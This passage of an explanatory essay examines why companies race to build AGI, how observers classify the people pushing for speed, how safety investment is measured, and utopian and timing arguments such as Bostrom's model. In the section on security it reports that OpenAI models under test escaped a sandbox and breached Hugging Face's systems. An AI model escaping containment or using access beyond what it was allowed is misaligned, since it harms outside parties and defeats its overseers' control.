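# Why developers race to build AGI, and what the race does to safety investment

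## The race to AGI and what counts as safety investment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Several companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build one before their rivals do, with money from large investors and support from governments. Many researchers, and some of the competitors, worry that a developer in a hurry may devote too little time and too few resources to safety.

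A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, and people in the field call their capacity "compute". OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

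Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The term describes an AI's level of ability, while the "general" in AGI refers to breadth. A pocket calculator, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean both breadth and a high level of ability, which is one reason arguments about its arrival make little progress.

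### No agreed finish line

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, later suggested it to a group of researchers who needed a book title, and they settled on it in 2002. They wanted a name for the original ambition of their field, at a time when "artificial intelligence" had come to include spam filters. This history comes from *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网.

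The companies that later set out to build AGI define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Google (2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", with no mention of autonomy or economic value. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a much higher bar. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A system that matched an ordinary office worker at most mental tasks would meet Google's definition but fall far short of Amodei's, which is closer to superintelligence.

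Outside the companies, *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from about thirty institutions, defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above top human level. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term is too vague to name any particular technology. As evidence, they quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

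These differences became most apparent with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared soon afterwards that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. ARC-AGI-3, a closely watched benchmark, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

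Because AGI is vaguely defined, a lab can announce that it has built AGI and keep racing, and its rivals have no reason to stop either. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but whether any project has met that condition depends on what counts as success. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also once gave AGI a contractual meaning, but that the companies have replaced that clause with a fixed term, and that Brockman now calls AGI more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

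### The competitors

As of December 2026, the main American competitors are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes Grok). The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Z.ai. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer.

Many of the American labs were started by people from earlier ones. Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Brockman left the payments company Stripe in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Musk and Sam Altman were among the other founders. By April 2018, when OpenAI published its charter, Musk had distanced himself from the company, according to The Next Web's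 *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021 because they believed safety-minded developers had to be at the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023. According to Aguirre, all four companies set out specifically to develop AGI, and Meta and Microsoft have since adopted much the same goal.

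Control of AI shifted along with the funding. In the online edition of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that AI was largely an academic subject until about 2020, and that researchers are no longer in charge of it now that very large companies treat it as engineering and product work. The competitors also follow one another's release schedules. Axios reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the Astra launch.

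### Motives and incentives

A motive is what an actor wants from building AGI, such as abundance, profit, power or safety from a rival. An incentive is a reward or penalty that the situation attaches to a choice, whatever the actor wants. People often confuse the two when they explain the race.

Suppose two labs finish training a model in March. The founders of one want AGI as early as possible because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. The founders of the other fear that AGI could kill many people, and they entered the field only so that somebody cautious would be among the leaders. In April, a large bank will sign a two-year contract with whichever lab has the better model on sale. If either lab spent six more weeks on safety tests, it would miss that date and lose the contract, whatever its founders' motives.

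The fearful founders might still wait. But they might also reason that losing the contract would weaken the careful lab and strengthen the careless one, and so decide that caution itself favors releasing in April. How often developers in this position wait, and how often they persuade themselves to rush, is an empirical question. The answer also affects the remedy, because who runs the labs matters a good deal if motives drive the decision, but if incentives drive it, new leaders would change little unless the rewards changed too.

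Two real rivals have described the pressure in similar terms. In its charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei, who left OpenAI to found a competitor, wrote that as commercial competition grows fiercer, companies will find it "increasingly hard to focus" on autonomy risks (the risk that AI systems act against human intentions).

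### The parts of safety investment

Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and testing time that a developer puts into making its systems safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. No single figure measures all of this. Outsiders can at best track the parts separately, and some of them don't appear in any budget.

| Part | What it covers | What an outsider may be able to see |
|---|---|---|
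| Staff | People who study, test and correct dangerous behaviour in models | Headcounts, team names, departures |
| Compute | Experiments on models' behaviour and inner workings; automated monitoring | The share of chips in safety work, if the lab reports it |
| Money | Salaries and chips, but also grants and fees to outside researchers and testers | Announced grants, rarely a full budget |
| Testing time | The search for dangerous abilities before customers get the model | Dates of outside testers' access; published test reports |
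| Security | Protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft; containment of models under test | Incident reports, outside audits |
| Delay and withholding | Sales and position that the lab gives up by waiting or by restricting a model | Postponed launches, limited releases |

The economist Li Gan divides a frontier lab's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. More compute for safety has to come from one of the other two, and taking it from capability research slows the lab down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates the slowdown by assuming that, for a model of given ability, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute behind it. A lab that halves capability research's share of compute then keeps 1/√2 of its pace, about 71%. In Gan's scenario, a lab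 at full speed needs 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Halving the share adds 4.1 months, or 7.5 months if the total stock of chips doesn't grow. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions, not measurements, but they show why a lab that fears being overtaken might consider the months it would lose by giving compute to safety, as well as the dollars.

Outsiders can observe testing time more easily than compute, but two labs could spend the same number of weeks on testing and learn very different amounts. In one demanding test, a lab deliberately trains a model to be good at a dangerous task, such as designing a biological agent, to find out how bad the worst case is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies about this kind of test. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI replied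 that it had done none for its model GPT-5.5, and argued that testing a version without the usual refusals was suitable for a model whose weights it does not release.

Security now includes containing models as well as keeping thieves out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after judging that the model's hacking ability might reach the highest danger level in the company's own policy, and then restricted the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The delay cost OpenAI whatever it would have earned in the meantime, but accountants don't record that loss as safety spending.

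### Why the total is hard to measure

Much of the work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy a set of files wants it to leave other files alone, and so does a safety researcher. Amodei, in the passage that Lockwood quotes, grants that the science of steering models "can have some commercial benefits". Counting all such work as safety investment would include ordinary product development in the total, but excluding all of it would omit some of the most useful safety research.

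In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, since its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It then said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Both statements are reasonable, but nobody can check whether the ratio is increasing without first separating safety progress from capability progress.

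Gan notes that a company renting out chips can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but has a harder time telling safety research from capability research. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also cites an Anthropic figure that puts safety at about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. Such disclosures are rare, and this one covers only research compute. If research took half of all the lab's compute, that 6% would be only 3% of the total.

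Labs could publish more than they do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how far AI systems are taking over AI research, rates researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively easy for companies to track. It suggests that governments collect some such figures in confidence, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Disclosure has recently declined. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

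Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine companies, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Those four also took the bottom four places in the institute's ranking. This is partly due to the scoring method, because answering the survey earns credit and graders have little to credit when a company publishes little. A low grade may therefore reflect weak safety work, secrecy, or both.

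Even if a lab disclosed all its spending, people could disagree about whether it had reduced its safety investment. If chips double every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a lab that devotes a constant 5% of its compute to safety also doubles its safety compute every six months. The amount has risen and the share has stayed flat, but if the lab's models have become dangerous faster than its safety compute has grown, its effort has fallen behind the need. The most informative comparison would be between what a lab spends on safety and what it would spend if it had no rivals. Nobody can observe the second amount directly, so researchers have to study it through formal models, experiments, comparisons between labs and the record of what companies did as competition increased.

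The remaining questions are why these companies, and the investors and governments behind them, race to build AGI, and whether racing reduces what they spend on making it safe.

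## How observers have sorted the people who push for speed

Since 2023, at least five sets of writers have divided the people who argue about AI into camps, each using a different criterion. These criteria include what a person hopes to gain from AGI, what they predict, what vocabulary they use, and where their ideas came from. Most of these writers oppose the race or want to curb the companies in it, and their labels reflect that.

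### Sorting by aims

The fullest list of people who want AGI soon comes from Leahy, Alfour and colleagues in *The Compendium* (2024), an online document about the danger that AGI will cause human extinction. It blames the race on "ideologically motivated individuals" who now have the backing of large technology companies. One of its authors, Connor Leahy, described its five groups in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*:

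- **Utopists** think they are the right people to build AGI and can use it to bring about a far better world. Leahy puts Anthropic here, along with many people at OpenAI and many effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason).
- **Big Tech** means the large corporations that see AI as a source of power and want more of it, whether or not they believe in utopia.
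- **Accelerationists** hold that technology is good, so people should build it and resist anyone who gets in the way.
- **Zealots** want AI to replace humanity. Leahy's examples include Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientist Rich Sutton. A more neutral word for such people is successionists.
- **Opportunists** follow money and status. Leahy remarks that they used to work on blockchain.

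Leahy says the groups overlap and the balance among them has changed. Utopists running small companies began the race. Then Google bought DeepMind, Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon backed Anthropic. Big Tech now supplies most of the resources. Leahy doesn't think money explains why the race began, because a hard-nosed financial analyst would have seen little sense in AGI before the current boom.

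The list is useful, but it uses different criteria for its five groups. Utopists are defined by their hopes, opportunists by their lack of conviction, and Big Tech by a type of company, so a Google executive could belong to three groups at once. The Big Tech group also combines two motives, profit and power, that have different implications for policy. A company that wants profit might slow down if speed became unprofitable, but one that wants power might accept losses to stay ahead.

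### Sorting by predictions and vocabulary

Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *The Compendium*, later helped write *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which divides expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to disarm everyone else easily. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but leave the economy and the system of states recognisable.

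Only the dominance doctrine gives a direct reason to race, because under it second place would be worth very little. Under the replacement doctrine, AI is an enormous but fairly ordinary commercial prize. The extinction doctrine seems like a reason to stop, yet the heads of three companies in the race, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

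Amadori and colleagues explain this by arguing that believers in dominance and believers in extinction mostly agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, and both mostly think nobody could restrain it once it was pursuing the wrong goals. The two groups disagree about whether engineers will learn to control it in time. A small difference in hope about that may lead one person to race and another to want the race banned, even if they agree on nearly everything else.

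Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort by attitudes to risk. They use a concept from the social study of science, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a shared picture of a desirable future that technology could help to bring about. They identify three:

- an existential-risk imaginary, concerned with catastrophe from AGI;
- an accelerationist one, which treats restraint as the main danger;
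- a critical one, concerned with present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each camp, looking at its vision of the future, its social values, its view of science and how much room it leaves for human choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, wrote the first text. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities, wrote the third. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat AI's course as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that people consider.

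Only Andreessen's text argues for speed, and none of the three texts comes from a frontier lab. The comparison therefore shows what one enthusiastic investor believes, but not how many of the people training the models agree with him.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 post on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sort people by the language they use. "Doomsayers" talk about safety, "reformers" about ethics and integrity, and "warriors" about national security and competition with China. The warriors come closest to being a group that pushes for speed. Schneier and Sanders think that some of them have real security concerns and that others simply want money.

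Observers can easily note the words people use about AI, but those words are a poor guide to who is building it because they are easy to adopt. Schneier and Sanders themselves suspect that when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for rules against criminals and terrorists, the rules would also have protected their companies from start-ups. They add that many researchers among the doomsayers are developing AI at full speed.

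### Sorting by ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the race to a family of ideas. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their work with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is an acronym for seven linked movements and beliefs, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains roughly as follows:

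| Letter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans |
| E | Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create or become new kinds of mind |
| S | Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| C | Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | A community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, devoted to clearer thinking and better decisions |
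| EA | Effective altruism | A community devoted to doing good with evidence and reason |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter a great deal in ethics |

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres dates the movement itself to the early 1990s and says it has had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

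The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan grants that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will greatly influence the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant.

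Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as one creed. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, call Torres's thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls it highly polemical and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

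The thesis is fairly persuasive about where some founders got their ideas. Leahy, whose politics and fears are rather different, also sees something ideological and "even religious" in the race. The thesis is much weaker as an explanation of speed. If the bundle includes both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, we can't infer from membership whether a person wants to accelerate or stop. And the beliefs of a company's founders in 2010 or 2015 don't explain why Amazon or Microsoft later paid for the chips.

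### Who made the labels

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy says openly that he meant his typology to "drive a wedge" between people who fear AGI and people who fear it but would build it anyway. He says policymakers in Washington hear from AI safety advocates that AI could kill everyone, ask whether to ban it, and are baffled when the advocates say no. Calling Anthropic's leaders "utopists" serves his purpose because it groups them with those racing to build AGI instead of with the safety advocates, where many of them would place themselves.

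While chief executive of Conjecture, an AI company in London, Connor Leahy held that no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future. He has since become US director of ControlAI, an advocacy group, and argues for a ban on superintelligence in the Modern CTO Podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. The other observers who have sorted the people pushing for speed have commitments too.

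| Typology | Its makers | What they call for |
|---|---|---|
| Five groups | Leahy and colleagues, three of whom have worked at Conjecture or ControlAI | Opposition to the race; global governance of AI |
| Three doctrines | Amadori and colleagues, all at Conjecture or ControlAI | The paper itself is a survey of opinion; for ControlAI, Leahy argues for a ban on superintelligence |
| TESCREAL | Gebru and Torres; Torres is a former longtermist | AI for defined tasks instead of AGI; Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research |
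| Three factions | Schneier and Sanders, who side with the reformers | Limits on corporate power; a publicly run AI project |
| Three imaginaries | Oldenburg and Papyshev, academics in Copenhagen and Hong Kong | Pragmatic regulation that avoids "speculative dogmatism" |

Few people call themselves utopists, zealots, opportunists or TESCREALists, though some proudly call themselves accelerationists. A hostile label may still be accurate, but opponents have a reason to pick the least attractive motive that fits, so it helps to compare the label with what the people it describes say they want.

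### Counting stated goals

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has made the one attempt to count those statements. GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) covered 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) covered 72 in 37 countries. The researchers read papers, websites and press articles, and sorted each project's stated goals into categories such as humanitarian (to benefit humanity), intellectual (to advance knowledge, or to achieve AGI for its own sake) and profit.

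In 2020, more than half of the 72 projects stated humanitarian goals, and intellectual goals were the second most common. Few projects stated profit as a goal, although 39 were based at least partly in private corporations. None stated military advantage or the personal benefit of its builders as a goal.

These results depend heavily on a coding rule. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements by a project or its team and ignored context, so a company that never mentioned money didn't count as seeking profit. They warn that many corporate projects may seek it anyway. The survey is good evidence of how developers presented themselves, but much weaker evidence of their motives. It also gave every project equal weight, although the largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest.

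The changes between the surveys also need careful reading, because the second survey used better search methods. GCRI notes that humanitarian goals overtook intellectual ones as the most common, and the number of projects in private corporations rose from 11 to 39. But when the researchers applied the better methods to 2017, they found 32 corporate projects in that year, so only seven of the 28 additional projects reflect real growth.

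The 2020 survey found a group of corporate projects that stated humanitarian goals and worked on AGI safety. Most academic projects with intellectual goals did not work on safety, and neither did many small companies. Because the survey relied on public statements, it can't show how much any project spent on safety.

In 2020, Anthropic and xAI did not yet exist. Two of the survey's four largest projects were academic brain-research efforts in Lausanne, and a project counted as "large" if it had about 50 or more full-time staff. Companies have since become more open about seeking profit. In 2025, Keep the Future Human listed profit and higher productivity for society among the drivers that most companies are "quite honest about".

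The aim has also become more ambitious. Amadori and colleagues report a marked rise in the number of efforts explicitly aimed at superintelligence, including ones at Meta and Alibaba. The 2020 survey found no sign of a government aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but four years later *The Compendium* predicted that nations would soon support the race. A new count would probably find more talk of profit and national power, though nobody seems to have made one.

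### People who fit several groups

The leaders of the race are hard to place in any of these schemes. Schneier and Sanders mention Elon Musk when discussing the doomsayers. Musk also signed a 2023 open letter, which Amadori and colleagues cite, asking for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments, and he founded xAI the same year. These actions would make sense if he changed his mind, wanted time to catch up, or feared AGI most in other people's hands.

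Observers differ even more on where to place Altman. Schneier and Sanders class him as a warrior, but he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Leahy cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat to humanity's survival. DAIR mentions his talk of seven trillion dollars in a passage about chief executives who promise utopia. In Leahy's scheme, he runs a company that utopists built and Big Tech funds.

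Leahy calls Amodei a utopist, yet Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe from AI, including through deliberate misuse. To stay at the frontier, as its founders intended, Anthropic also needs investors and customers. Hope, fear of worse developers and the need for revenue are all reasons to keep building.

Mixed motives are hard to sort mainly because, when all of a person's motives favour speed, observers can't tell which one matters most by watching that person race. They could learn more from a case where the motives conflict. Suppose every rival agreed to slow down, and outsiders could check that they had. A developer who raced only to stay ahead of careless rivals would then have no reason to hurry. One who raced for profit would still be tempted to cheat, and one who thought delay would lead to deaths might refuse to sign at all.

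Asking people why they want to build AGI is of limited help in sorting them. The LessWrong forum thread *Why do some people invest much of their energy trying to discover how to make AGI?* lists reasons that include ending scarcity, becoming immortal, impressing investors, and having a say when somebody builds AGI anyway, and one person could sincerely give all of them. Leahy adds that the race selects for certain opinions, since anyone worried enough about AGI to refuse to build it would leave the leading labs. He gives an AGI developer's reassurances no more weight than an oil executive's view that climate change is a minor problem. This selection is a good reason to be cautious about what developers say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or insincere. Campaigners are selected in a similar way, since they would be unlikely to stay in their jobs if they came to think AGI was safe.

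### Four motives

For these reasons it is better to sort motives than people, and to let one person have several. Four cover most of the case for speed:

- **Utopian:** AGI would bring such large benefits that delay has a terrible cost. This is the motive of *The Compendium*'s utopists.
- **Accelerationist:** faster technological progress is good in itself or by default, and restraint does more harm than speed. Successionists, who would accept or welcome AI in humanity's place, are a small and distinct group who often reach the same practical conclusion.
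- **Commercial:** AGI, or the attempt to build it, will bring profit, investment or status. This covers the opportunists and much of what Leahy means by Big Tech.
- **Strategic:** somebody else will build AGI first and will misuse it, lose control of it or dominate everyone with it. Schneier and Sanders's warriors reason this way about China, and cautious developers reason this way about careless ones.

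The division leaves out curiosity, even though intellectual goals came second in the 2020 survey. Many researchers surely still want to know whether a machine can think as broadly as a person. But curiosity gives them little reason to finish this year instead of next, unless they also want to be first.

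## The utopian case: what AGI would bring and what delay would cost

People with the utopian motive want AGI soon because they expect it to end diseases and poverty that will otherwise keep killing people. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind described the plan as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Rudolf and Florence, who quote him in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that over 50 million people a year die against their will. They argue that medicine could eventually prevent all of those deaths and should do so as fast as possible.

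Advocates of AGI also make an economic case. For the past few centuries, more people meant more ideas, which meant more wealth and food, which meant more people. That loop is failing because the world's population will probably be shrinking by the end of this century. AI could replace it, since wealth would buy energy to run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Across 142 countries, people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life (the correlation is 0.79 with income on a logarithmic scale), though a comparison between countries can't prove that money causes the difference.

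### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of what powerful AI could do for health, mental health, poverty, peace and work. He starts by asking what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. His answers include the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

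In biology, he thinks a shortage of talent matters more than any of these. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. His favourite example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If millions of AI researchers made such discoveries ten times as fast, the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments must be done in sequence.

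Amodei expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases;
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease;
- cures for most mental illness;
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He says the list is not based on a rigorous method. The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight, because nobody counts the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere. It makes faster discovery plausible but gives little support to the figure of ten.

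Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, although he also asks the industry to slow down in the same essay.

### The argument in steps

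The utopian case for speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI would end or greatly reduce disease, poverty and other great harms.
2. Every year without AGI leaves those harms in place.
3. The risks of AGI are smaller than its benefits, or people can manage them.
4. So developers should build AGI soon.

People who accept all three premises may still disagree about how soon to build AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity can overcome the risks if it acts decisively and carefully, and that the odds are good. That fits his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. But a surgeon who would accept those odds for a dying patient would reject them for a healthy one, and views on timing may likewise depend on how urgently people think humanity needs AGI.

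### Deaths from waiting and deaths from haste

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a developer could finish AGI in 2029, or in 2030 with an extra year of safety work, and AGI would immediately prevent half of all deaths. Finishing in 2029 would then save 31 million lives. But if skipping the safety work also made human extinction slightly more likely, the expected number of deaths from haste would be the added risk multiplied by the world's eight billion people.

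| Extra chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected losses if 10 quadrillion future people also count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 0.4 percentage points | 32 million | 40 trillion |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

If only living people count, haste is worthwhile when it adds less than about 0.4 percentage points of risk, but if future people count equally, an added risk of three in a billion is too much. The second threshold is based on 10 quadrillion (10^16) future people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many could yet live on Earth. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses the same estimate in a similar calculation.

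Two people could agree about the benefits and dangers of AGI and still reach opposite conclusions about how fast to build it, if one counts only existing people and the other also counts people who might exist. Philosophers call the first view "person-affecting" and the second "impersonal".

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the impersonal view and estimated that humanity forgoes at least ten trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

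The same paper noted that a person-affecting view changes the answer. Someone who cares about existing people needs them to survive until the benefits arrive, and so has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first. Bostrom took up that calculation 23 years later.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

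The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

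(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold falls if the benefit is smaller. With Amodei's lifespan of 150, a person of 33 would have 117 years left, and the threshold would be about 66%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

These figures say little about whether to wait, because the alternative in each case is never to build superintelligence at all. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Safety work steadily lowers the chance of catastrophe, while people keep dying during the wait. The best delay is

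t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Chance falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
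|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast.

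However, Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At its death rate of 1/40 a year, about 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive now are young enough to expect to live for decades. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points and averts 160 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million that would occur during the wait. With real death rates, it would make sense to wait longer than the eight months in the table.

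In Bostrom's refined models, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Assuming a much better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best policy is to decide whether to launch or wait based on the results, rather than fix a date in advance.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress.

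Bostrom is wary of pauses that start earlier or that governments impose. Research might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended, or a short pause might become permanent. He doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities or include them in the model.

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says that he set the impersonal analysis aside and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, under a heading that leaves out these qualifications: "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

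### Whose risk is it to take?

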